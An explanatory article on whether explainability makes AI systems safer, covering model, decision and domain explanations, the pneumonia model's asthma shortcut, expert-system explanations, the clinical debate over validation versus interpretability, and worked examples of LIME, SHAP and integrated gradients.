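# Does explainability make AI systems safe? What explanations of models, domains and single decisions each achieve

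## Three things an explanation can be about

Explainability is the degree to which people can find out how an artificial intelligence (AI) system works or why it produced a particular output. The term is used mostly for machine learning, in which a program builds a model from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Machine-learned models estimate a patient's risk of dying, score loan applications and write chatbots' replies. Many are black boxes. They contain thousands or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and a person who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about what the model will do. The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods that describe such models in terms people can understand.

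An explanation of an AI system can be about how the model behaves as a whole, why it gave a particular output for one case, or what it has learned about the part of the world its examples came from. Doctors, regulators and engineers ask for explanations partly because they expect an explained system to be safer. That expectation doesn't distinguish between these kinds, and a correct explanation of one kind can miss a danger that another would reveal.

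### Safety, assurance and explanation

Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* argues that sustained progress on AI safety is unlikely without a shared understanding of the term. Engineering has had a working definition for decades. ISO/IEC (1990), a guide from two international standards bodies, defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Keyence's *Risk and Safety*, using the same guide's wording, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A safe system therefore still carries some risk, and people have to decide how much to tolerate. The *safety* entry (2023) in Electropedia, an international electrical vocabulary, advises deciding this case by case.

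Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave as intended, including safely, in the place where people use it. Engineers usually build that confidence by checking the system against a specification. Jia, McDermid and Lawton (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, point out that machine learning often offers no clear specification to check against, and that people cannot easily inspect the learned model. This is why there is interest in using explanations as a substitute. But explanation is not the same as assurance, because an engineer can explain a dangerous system perfectly. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* treats explainability as possibly only a first step, and assurance of particular properties as a separate measure.

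An explanation is an account that answers somebody's question about why or how. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read directly, so that the model is its own explanation; a short list of if-then rules is one example. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that someone applies after training. It often takes the form of a feature attribution, a list of numbers saying how much each input feature contributed to an output. (Some attribution methods work by altering the input slightly and fitting a simple stand-in model to the results.)

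An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model computes, and its plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. An interpretable model is its own faithful explanation, at least for a reader who reads all of it. A post-hoc explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

### The model, the output and the domain

A trained model *f* takes an input *x* and produces an output *f(x)*. In a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia, *x* might be a patient's age, temperature, blood test results and medical history, and *f(x)* the estimated probability that the patient dies. The domain is whatever produced the training data, which here includes the patients and their illnesses as well as the hospitals, the doctors' habits and the way clerks filled in the records.

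A model explanation describes how the model *f* behaves or computes across all its inputs. A decision explanation gives the reason *f* produced the output *f(x)* for one particular input *x*. A domain explanation states the regularities in the world that *f* has learned, as claims about the world rather than about *f*.

Questions about a whole model and about a single decision can have different true answers. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a pneumonia model whose predicted risk rises with age from about 50 to the late eighties, and a description of the whole model would rightly include this. But the model also has a term for the combination of age and cancer, which among cancer patients is highest for the youngest and declines with age. So "young patients are at low risk" is a poor explanation of the score for a 25-year-old with cancer,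 even if it summarises the age curve well.

The same model's heart-rate curve shows how explaining a model differs from explaining its domain. Predicted risk is high for very slow and very fast hearts and barely changes between 40 and 120 beats a minute. This describes *f* accurately but should not be read as a finding about hearts, because the data contain no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Record-keeping explains that stretch of the curve. Hospitals had apparently treated everyone in that range as normal, and the database stored both "normal" and "not measured" as zero, the value recorded for 91 per cent of the patients.

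The explanations also require different evidence to check. To test a model explanation or a decision explanation, an auditor needs access to the model, so that they can change the inputs and see whether the outputs change as described. A domain explanation has to be checked against what happens in hospitals, so access to the model isn't enough to settle it.

### Explanation in expert systems

Designers of AI systems encountered these distinctions long before machine learning dominated the field. In the 1970s and 1980s, much AI research was on expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules collected from human specialists. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a review of the explanations such programs gave, sorted them into reasoning traces, strategic explanations and deep explanations. Its example is a program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead car engine.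 A reasoning trace reports that the user mentioned spluttering and that a rule connects spluttering with the filter. A strategic explanation reports that the program checked the fuel system before the other engine systems because the symptoms suggested a fuel problem. The deep explanation, the only one of the three that is about cars, is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor.

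MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, produced reasoning traces. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, to the rules that could establish it, and prompted the user for missing facts. The user could type WHY to see which rule had led to a prompt, or HOW to see how the program had reached or could reach a sub-goal. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) reproduces a session in which MYCIN prompts for whether a patient lives in a crowded environment. In reply to WHY, it prints a rule that bacterial meningitis, no organisms visible in the stained sample, and crowded living conditions together give weak evidence (a weight of 0.2) for the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis*. This is a faithful decision explanation because it shows the rule that the program is applying.

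MYCIN's explanation still leaves out the strategy behind the rule. The rule tests for meningitis before it tests whether the meningitis is bacterial, because the specialist who wrote it moved from general diseases to specific ones. MYCIN followed that strategy but contained no statement of it, so it could not print one. NEOMYCIN, its successor, stored the diagnostic strategy as separate, general rules. When asked WHY it wanted to know about a recent stay in hospital, NEOMYCIN answered that it was rounding out the diagnostic information by looking into past medical history. Because the strategy applied to every patient, these explanations are a loose forerunner of the model explanation, though NEOMYCIN described a procedure and a modern model explanation usually describes how outputs depend on inputs.

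Neither the traces nor the strategy explained why a rule was medically sound. One MYCIN rule forbade tetracycline for children under seven because the drug discolours young children's teeth, but a program can apply the rule correctly without containing that fact. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found the same gap in a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program could translate its own code into English, so it could report that it set a reduction factor to 0.75 when blood calcium was high, but not why calcium mattered. Swartout compared this to baking a cake successfully without knowing what the baking powder is for.

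His remedy, XPLAIN, had a second program write the dosing program and record its reasons. The writing program started from the goal of administering digitalis and drew on a store of causal facts and a store of general principles. One fact was that low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over its pacing, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. Another was that too much digitalis has the same effect. One principle was to give less of a drug when the patient has a condition that makes its dangerous effects worse. When a doctor typed "why" at the prompt for potassium, XPLAIN looked up the facts and the principle that had produced that step and printed the causal chain, which is a domain explanation linked to the line of code it justified.

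This literature also anticipated the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. Swartout warned about "canned" text, explanations that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of the code, because anyone can later change the code without updating the text. Southwick complained about explanations that make users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it.

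XPLAIN had an advantage over machine-learned models because people had typed in its medical knowledge, so the reasons existed before the program did. A model trained on patient records learns regularities that nobody wrote down, so people who know how the data arose have to supply the domain explanation afterwards.

Later research on explaining learned models mostly sorts explanations into "local" ones, about a single output, and "global" ones, about the model. This scheme has no separate category for the domain, since a global explanation covers all inputs but still describes only *f*. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2023) reviewed nine papers on explaining neural networks through human concepts and found that most presented local and global understanding as a dichotomy. It also found the papers unclear about whether they aimed to understand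 the model or to give people something to act on where the model is used. Nine papers from a narrow search are not enough to draw conclusions about the whole field, but this confusion has practical consequences, which a medical project had already encountered in the 1990s.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compares eight ways of building a predictive model, using data on 14,199 adults admitted to American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11 per cent of whom died. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that the project's clinicians would tolerate about one death per hundred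 among the patients that a model labelled low risk.

One of the eight methods learned if-then rules. According to Caruana and colleagues, it learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than others. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia. (The 1995 paper lists asthma among the inputs but does not include this rule, so the story rests on later accounts by Rich Caruana, who worked on the project.) The team decided not to use its neural networks on patients, although they were its most accurate models. It chose logistic regression, a simpler method in which anyone can see and change the weight on asthma. The team knew ways to repair the asthma problem in a neural network, but worried because it could not tell what else in the network needed repair.

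Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained an interpretable model on the same patients. It adds up separate contributions:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one finding, and each fᵢⱼ is a small map for a pair of findings. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds of dying (the log-odds), and the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns it into a probability. The model has 56 terms, 46 for single findings and 10 for pairs. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the one who died as riskier 85.7 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for logistic regression.

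The model explanation is the set of curves, in which the asthma term is negative. Anyone who reads the terms can see that the model lowers the predicted risk of every asthmatic patient, and an expert can set the term to zero or redraw it. The curves also showed similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s team had missed. The main benefit of a model explanation here is that it lets people find problems they hadn't thought to look for, which the neural networks didn't allow.

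The asthma curve does not show whether the asthma effect is a mistake, because that depends on what the model is used for. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) observes that an insurer forecasting deaths would want the effect left in, because it makes the forecasts more accurate. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs it removed. Test results don't help either, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same kind of care. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) notes that the model's high test accuracy comes partly from predicting these effects.

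The domain explanation settles the matter. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Asthma is therefore a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores would take away the treatment that had made the scores low. Holmberg and colleagues, borrowing from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguish "what if I see?" questions from "what if I do?" questions. A hospital choosing where to treat a patient is asking a "what if I do?" question, which a model trained on associations cannot answer because it can answer only "what if I see?" questions.

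Ambrosino and colleagues had already stated the general problem without explaining any model. Their data covered only hospital patients, so relying on any model trained on them means assuming that patients at low risk in hospital would do as well at home. The story about asthma has less evidence behind it than its fame might suggest. It came from the project's doctors, who according to Caruana thought patients with asthma "probably" got faster and more intensive care. He doesn't report a check against treatment records in either of his accounts. For lung disease and chest pain, Caruana and colleagues say only that they suspect something similar.

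A domain explanation also does not show what any particular model has learned. The Pittsburgh team felt certain that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too, but they had no way to check. Caruana argues that deleting asthma from the data would not have been a reliable fix, because a retrained model can shift some of the effect onto findings that go along with asthma, where it is harder to see. He prefers to keep the variable and edit what the model learned from it.

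A decision explanation concerns one patient's score. Caruana and colleagues plot the asthma term without printing its value, so this example uses an invented value of −0.30 and an invented patient, who is 45 and has asthma. The baseline score is −2.20, a risk of about 10 per cent. Her age contributes −0.27, as in the published model, and her other findings together contribute −1.93. The asthma term then lowers her score from −4.40, a risk of 1.2 per cent, to −4.70, a risk of 0.9 per cent. If the hospital sends home everyone below 1 per cent, she goes home because of the asthma term.

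Her list of contributions is an exact feature attribution, because the model is a sum. A doctor who reads the whole list will see that asthma's contribution is negative and may well object, but a shorter list could easily hide it. For a second model, which predicts returns to hospital, Caruana and colleagues show the six terms that most increase an individual patient's risk. A similar list here would omit asthma, because it lowers the score. A doctor who catches the error and keeps this patient in hospital corrects only one decision. The −0.30 stays in the model and will lower the next asthmatic patient's score by the same amount.

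## How an explanation could reduce harm

An explanation does not by itself change a model's output. The 45-year-old with asthma scores 0.9 per cent whether or not a list of contributions appears beside her score. She goes home unless somebody reads the list, objects to the asthma term and can keep her in hospital.

### From a fault to a prevented injury

An explanation prevents an injury only if all of these things happen:

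1. The system has a fault that would hurt someone.
2. The explanation shows the fault.
3. The right person sees the explanation and understands what it shows.
4. That person is able to act on it.
5. The action removes the harm.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) observes that companies and researchers have focused more on the algorithms that produce explanations than on the people who use them. Even a faithful explanation cannot prevent harm if its reader cannot follow it. According to *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023), an explanation written for people with a computing background may help a manufacturer or an auditor but gives most doctors almost no insight, while one simple enough for patients is of little use to a doctor. *Explanation for Whom?* (2026) adds that even expert readers, such as a developer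 and a regulator, can read the same feature attribution carefully and still disagree over whether it explains anything.

A reader may also understand an explanation but be unable to act on it. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a program that marks the parts of a breast scan that most influenced its high-risk classification. The marks may fall in sensible places, but they give a doctor who disagrees little reason to change her mind. Even a doctor who spots an error, such as the asthma term, can admit the patient only if a bed is free and the patient agrees to stay.

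Some invented numbers show how quickly these losses add up. Suppose a hospital's model makes 10,000 recommendations a year about whether to admit a patient, and 300 of them are wrong in a way that would injure the patient. Without explanations, doctors notice 100 of the 300 from their own examinations and overrule them, so 200 patients come to harm. The hospital then adds a decision explanation to every recommendation. Among the 200 faults that used to slip through, the explanation shows the fault in 60 per cent of cases. The doctor sees and understands it in 50 per cent of those, can act in 80 per cent of the remainder, and prevents the injury in 75 per cent of the cases where she acts:

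200 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 36

Each step succeeds at least half the time, but the explanations protect only 36 of the 200 patients. Even a method that showed every fault would protect only 60, because the doctors would be no better at understanding or acting on what they saw.

Each percentage applies only to the cases that passed the earlier steps, which makes it hard to do the calculation with figures from published studies. One study might measure how often a method shows a fault, and another how well doctors understand obvious faults. Multiplying the two results would probably give too high a figure, because a fault that is hard to show is likely to be hard to understand too.

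The same explanations can also cause injuries. A doctor who would have overruled a wrong recommendation may accept it after reading a plausible reason for it. Accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. If this happens with 15 of the 100 faults that doctors used to catch, the net benefit is 36 − 15 = 21 patients, and injuries fall from 200 to 179. If it happens with 36 of them, the benefit disappears. Explanations may also lead doctors to overrule some of the 9,700 sound recommendations. If they overruled one in a thousand, and each of those roughly ten wrong decisions injured a patient, the net benefit would drop from 21 to about 11.

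Babic and colleagues call the source of this false reassurance "ersatz understanding". A post-hoc explanation that is plausible but unfaithful makes readers think they understand the model better than they do. Readers may then combine the explanation with what they already believed and arrive at a misleading story. Finding out how often this happens requires trials with users, because it cannot be determined from the quality of the explanation method alone.

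If all 200 injuries come from a single flaw in the model, such as the asthma term, doctors have to catch it again for every patient, while an engineer who finds it before release and edits the model prevents all 200. With the same 18 per cent chance of success as the doctors, she would also prevent 36 injuries on average, though the actual result would be either 200 or none. Her chances should be better, since she has more time than a doctor on a ward and can change the model itself.

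### Who needs an explanation, and when

The right person to receive an explanation therefore depends on the fault and the timing. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) matches groups of people with their purposes in seeking an explanation and with when they need it. It lists six purposes: clarity, compliance with laws and standards, confidence in the system's outputs, consent and control, challenge to a particular output, and continual improvement. The table restates this scheme in terms of model explanations and decision explanations.

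| Who | When | Purpose | Model explanation | Decision explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Before release | Confidence, compliance | Yes | No |
| Service provider | Before release | Confidence, compliance, continual improvement | Yes | No |
| Expert user, such as a doctor | At the moment of decision | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | Yes | Yes |
| End user, such as a driver | At the moment of decision | Consent and control, challenge | No | Yes |
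| Affected person, such as a patient | At the moment of decision, or later in a legal dispute | Challenge | No | Yes |
| Accident investigator | After the accident | Clarity, compliance, continual improvement | Yes | Yes |

McDermid and colleagues based the scheme on their own experience of working with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical studies to confirm it. The scheme lists what people want explanations for, but it isn't evidence that existing methods meet those needs. It has no column for domain explanations. The closest category in the original is an explanation of the training data, meaning how people chose, collected and prepared it, which McDermid and colleagues assign to everyone except the end user. For the pneumonia model, a regulator would have learned from this explanation that every patient in the data had received hospital care.

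McDermid and colleagues describe all six purposes as broadly ethical, but judging whether explanations make a system safer requires separating them. Confidence and continual improvement mostly concern safety, while consent and challenge mostly concern people's rights. A rejected mortgage applicant may deserve to know why the bank turned her down even if the decision was correct and an explanation would prevent no injury. She often wants a justification, a good reason for treating her that way. McDermid and colleagues stress that explanation methods cannot supply one, because these methods only describe how an output came about. The people who chose the data and trained the model have to defend those choices.

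A right to an explanation can reduce safety. Babic and colleagues, who oppose a general requirement to explain medical AI, make an exception for a system that predicts kidney damage in order to decide which patients get one of a limited number of dialysis machines. There they would accept a less accurate model if it were interpretable, for the sake of a fair procedure. *“Just” accuracy?* likewise holds that procedural fairness demands explainability when hospitals ration care. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reply in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* that if a person makes the final allocation and only consults the model, patients can still understand and appeal that person's decision. On consent, Blackman and Veerapen note that doctors already treat patients whose illness has no known cause, and nobody argues that these patients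 are unable to consent.

Some purposes of explanation involve safety in some cases but not in others. "Consent and control" covers a person agreeing to a digital assistant's suggestion, but also a driver who, for safety, has to understand why an automated car is handing back the wheel. A challenge can have safety benefits too. It starts with one person's complaint about one output, but a lawyer who takes up the case may ask for a model explanation to see whether the system is biased against a whole group.

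Regulators and providers have the best opportunity to prevent harm, because they can stop or change a system before anyone uses it. Suppose a regulator is choosing between two almost equally accurate models of when to take patients off a ventilator. Feature attributions can show that only one of them gives much weight to age and gender. Biecek and Samek argue in *Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024) that researchers neglect this kind of use. They distinguish explanations that help experts find weaknesses in a model from explanations that address lay users' trust and rights. An engineer needs an explanation that is faithful and useful for repairs, even if it is complicated, while a bank customer needs a simple one. Biecek and Samek also complain that reviewers of scientific papers often demand trials on a wide range of users even for methods that only developers will see.

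A doctor at the bedside has to judge a single recommendation, often quickly, but she can see the patient and may have a biopsy result that the model never received. A decision explanation lets her compare what the model used with what she knows. She is also the person most at risk of being falsely reassured. Drivers have even less time, and McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations given at the moment of decision would help them in practice. They suggest it may be justifiable to give a car a more powerful model and reserve explanations for incident investigators.

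Investigators start work after an injury has happened, so their findings can protect only later users. Babic and colleagues warn that post-hoc explanations may hinder this work. An AI product can contain several black boxes, and an investigator who combines approximate explanations of each may end up further from the source of the mistake. The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* (2023) reports that Pierce and colleagues also distinguish between present and future patients. They hold that accuracy is enough to justify treating today's patient, and that the most compelling reason to require a scientific or causal explanation (a domain explanation) is that it may improve care later.

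### Whether validated performance is enough

A hospital could rely on evidence that the system works instead of explanations. Writers on medical AI have long disagreed about whether such evidence is enough. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications, spanning six years, that argue for or against the need for explainable clinical AI. They found no consensus and no shift in opinion in either direction.

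The ethicist Alex John London is the leading advocate of putting accuracy first. As Hatherley and colleagues report his argument, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. It matters more to patients that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. Less accurate models put patients at risk, and London writes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for that risk.

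Blackman and Veerapen give a related argument from mathematical optimisation. The models that people can understand are a subset of all the models that could do a job. If *U*(*f*) is the benefit of using model *f*, then

max *U*(*f*) over explainable models ≤ max *U*(*f*) over all models

This is true, but developers cannot observe *U* directly. They choose a model by its performance on test data, which can rise while the real benefit falls, as happened with the asthma term. An explanation can reveal when this happens, so a team that considers only explainable models may choose a better model than it otherwise would, even if there is a still better black box that the team would never have identified.

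A defender of validation can answer that the hospital ran the wrong test, and that evidence about which patients can safely stay at home would have exposed the problem without any explanation. This is a good reply, but it depends on somebody realising in advance which test to run, and running it on real patients could be dangerous.

Babic and colleagues argue that the right test, at least for higher-risk devices, is a well-designed clinical trial, which measures how a system performs when its intended users operate it. Such a trial would measure the difference between 200 injuries and 179 directly, without estimating the separate steps. They liken an approved AI device to an approved drug, which doctors prescribe because they trust the regulator and other experts, often without knowing the trial results. But they also report that for most medical AI devices cleared in the United States by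 2021, manufacturers only had to show substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, usually without a clinical trial.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a more accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if people respond to it well. Doctors may reject advice from a system they can't understand, even when following it would produce better results, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors use properly could do more good. London's side can agree that accuracy doesn't guarantee better health, but conclude that hospitals should therefore measure health, since a trial can show whether an explanation improves it. Greater willingness to use a system isn't a safety benefit in itself, because it increases acceptance of wrong outputs as well as right ones.

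Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) take a middle position in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They describe how current methods can fail in decisions about individual patients, and they recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead, which means testing on data from the developers' own source and then on data from elsewhere. They caution against requiring explainability. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises the distinction behind this position: explanations can be useful for examining a system in general, but users often can't judge whether the explanation of a single case makes sense, so they rely on an unwarranted intuition.

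Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mostly affects certain kinds of data, especially images. If a method highlights a kidney-shaped area of a scan, nobody can be sure that the model has recognised a kidney, because single pixels have no meaning. Entries in a health record do have meaning, so a doctor who learns that a patient's glucose level drove the output may have enough information to judge whether the output is sensible. Cinà and colleagues add that doctors who check single outputs can notice a wider problem and report it.

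In the invented hospital, doctors understood the fault in 60 of the 200 cases. If each of those faults independently has a one-in-twenty chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report in a year is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. If all the cases share one cause, a single report could lead to a repair that protects everyone. This weakens the case for restricting explanations to audits, provided that someone at the hospital reads the reports and that false reassurance doesn't do more damage in the meantime.

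### Interpretable models instead of post-hoc explanations

Much of this criticism applies only to post-hoc explanations. Babic and colleagues point out that an approximation of a black box cannot match it perfectly, because then the two would be identical. According to Hatherley and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions without first showing that no interpretable model can reach the same accuracy. She calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as much of the data in medicine. The differences in performance between methods are often small, and interpretability can improve accuracy because people who understand a model's results can use them to improve the data and the next version of the model.

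If Rudin is right, London's objection is much weaker in these cases, because patients would give up nothing. Her rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a black box. Babic and colleagues agree that simpler models often do about as well on structured data with meaningful features, but they expect a real loss of accuracy for images and genetic sequences. Rudin and a co-author, Joanna Radin, cite image-recognition studies that added interpretability constraints with little loss of accuracy, and suggest that researchers have hardly tried. McDermid and colleagues, however, regard interpretable models as less powerful than many alternatives and would weigh performance against explainability for each use.

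Biecek and Samek reject the division into interpretable models and black boxes. A linear model or a decision tree with hundreds of variables can be very hard to analyse, and they think even ten parameters are enough to cause difficulty. They also fear that people will assume a model labelled "transparent" is correct and unbiased. The pneumonia model partly supports their argument, because it was interpretable and still contained the asthma error. But its readers could be certain that each curve was part of the calculation, and they could edit the ones they distrusted. Readers of a post-hoc explanation can do neither, so Rudin's distinction still holds, even if it is one of degree.

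### When use differs from the test

Trial results apply to the conditions of the trial. Cinà and colleagues note that trials often recruit unrepresentative patients or go out of date quickly, and that an AI system may become less reliable when its input data change. Software can also spread to many hospitals very fast. Cinà and colleagues conclude that clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of human control. They respond to the comparison with aspirin by pointing out that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because a machine with known ways of failing needs an operator who knows something about how it works.

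They suggest that developers use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before anyone pays for a trial. They don't offer explanation as a replacement for trials, and they accept that it is generally not evidence of cause and effect. They also suggest that regulators require developers to justify the method they chose, but don't ask regulators to mandate particular methods.

Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data, just as she would before applying the results of a drug trial. To make that comparison, she needs good documentation of how the developers built and tested the system, and an explanation of the output adds little. An explanation can look reasonable even when the patient is unlike those in the training data and the output is wrong.

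The pneumonia project partly supports both sides. Ambrosino and colleagues warned, without relying on an explanation, that hospital data might be misleading about care at home, but their warning was too general to identify which patients were in danger. The curves for lung disease and chest pain suggested two groups that might be, and comparing a new patient's age or sex with the training data would not have identified either group.

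Blackman and Veerapen find the arguments against black boxes compelling where a system acts autonomously. No doctor reads the explanation of a decision there before the system acts, so even a faithful explanation cannot prevent injury in that case. Explanations can then reduce harm only through people who examine the system before release or while it is in use, and who have the power to change it or switch it off.

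## How a single decision is explained, and how the methods fail

Unlike the interpretable pneumonia model, a neural network contains no list of contributions that a doctor could read. To explain one of its outputs, someone has to run a program that probes the network and summarises how it behaves near the input that produced that output. Most research on explaining AI concerns programs of this kind. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. Most of the methods explained single outputs, and feature attribution was the most common form of explanation.

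In an invented example, a black box estimates a patient's risk of complications from two findings, A and B. An explanation method can hide either finding by replacing it with a neutral value. The estimated risk is 10% with both findings hidden, 16% with only A known, 14% with only B known and 30% with both known. A alone therefore adds 6 percentage points and B alone adds 4, but together they add 20. The extra 10 points come from their combination, and the model doesn't determine how to divide them between A and B. Each attribution method has its own rule for doing so.

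### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME fits a simple model to a black-box model's behaviour around one input. It uses only the black-box model's outputs, so it works on any model that someone can run.

The person running LIME supplies the input *x*, access to the black box *f*, and a way of splitting the input into parts that people recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of an image. The program then goes through these steps:

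1. It makes many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off.
2. It runs the black box on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It picks a small number *K* of influential parts and fits a weighted linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from those parts.

The result is a list of *K* parts, each with a coefficient that is positive if the part raises the output and negative if it lowers it. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

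L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here *z* is an altered copy and *z′* is a row of ones and zeros that records which parts the copy kept. Ω(g) penalises complexity and in practice rules out any *g* with more than *K* parts. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

In the two-finding example, suppose the original has a weight of 1, each copy with one finding hidden has a weight of 1/2, and the copy with both hidden has a weight of 1/4. The best fit is then

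g = 5.56 + 12.67·A + 10.67·B

where A and B are 1 if known and 0 if hidden. This gives about 28.9 for the patient instead of the true 30, because a linear formula cannot reproduce the extra 10 exactly. The coefficients also depend on the width of the neighbourhood. If all four versions count equally, they are 11 and 9, and as the neighbourhood shrinks they approach 16 and 14. The black box is the same throughout.

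Even an approximate list can be very informative. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out messages. LIME's list for one message included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. Anyone who sees this knows that the 94 per cent will not carry over to other texts. (Finding such shortcuts without knowing in advance what to look for is harder, and researchers have tested it separately.)

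Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases where LIME cannot work. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, switching patches on and off will never reveal this, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will be faithful there. LIME can measure how well its linear model fits the altered copies and report this to the user. It generates the copies randomly, so a second run may produce a somewhat different list. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME's explanations have sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

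### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In a model, the features are the players and the output is the payoff. The calculation starts with every feature hidden, reveals them one at a time, and notes how much each one changes the output. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. With two findings there are only two orders:

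| Order | Change when A appears | Change when B appears |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 16 − 10 = 6 | 30 − 16 = 14 |
| B, then A | 30 − 14 = 16 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 11 | 9 |

A receives 11 and B receives 9. With the starting value of 10, they add up to the output of 30. But removing A would lower the output by 16, from 30 to 14. A doctor who read the 11 as the effect of removing A would expect a risk of 19% and be wrong by five percentage points. An attribution divides up the output the model gave and does not predict the effect of a change.

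For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where *F* is the set of all features, the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and f(S) is the output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. In SHAP, f(S) is the model's average output over cases that share the known features, and the starting value is its average output overall. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the effects add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes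 so that the feature contributes more.

The exact calculation needs an output for every combination of features. The 46 findings in the pneumonia model have about 70 trillion combinations, so SHAP estimates the values instead. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear model as LIME does. LIME's designers chose their weights by rule of thumb, while Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the regression return Shapley values. In the two-finding example, these weights force the fit to match the outputs of 10 and 30 exactly, which gives Shapley values of 11 and 9.

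The estimates usually take a further shortcut and treat the features as independent. The program then fills in a hidden feature with values from other people's records without checking that they are compatible with the known ones. It may combine a small child's weight with an adult's height and run the model on the result. The training data contained no such patient, but the predicted risk still goes into the average.

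### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks that uses the network's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. The gradient alone can be a misleading explanation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

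Their remedy is to add up gradients along a path. The user supplies the input *x* and a baseline *x′* that stands for the absence of information, such as a completely black image. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, calculates the gradient at many points on the way, and multiplies the average for each feature by the distance that the feature travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

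The method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per explanation. Its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

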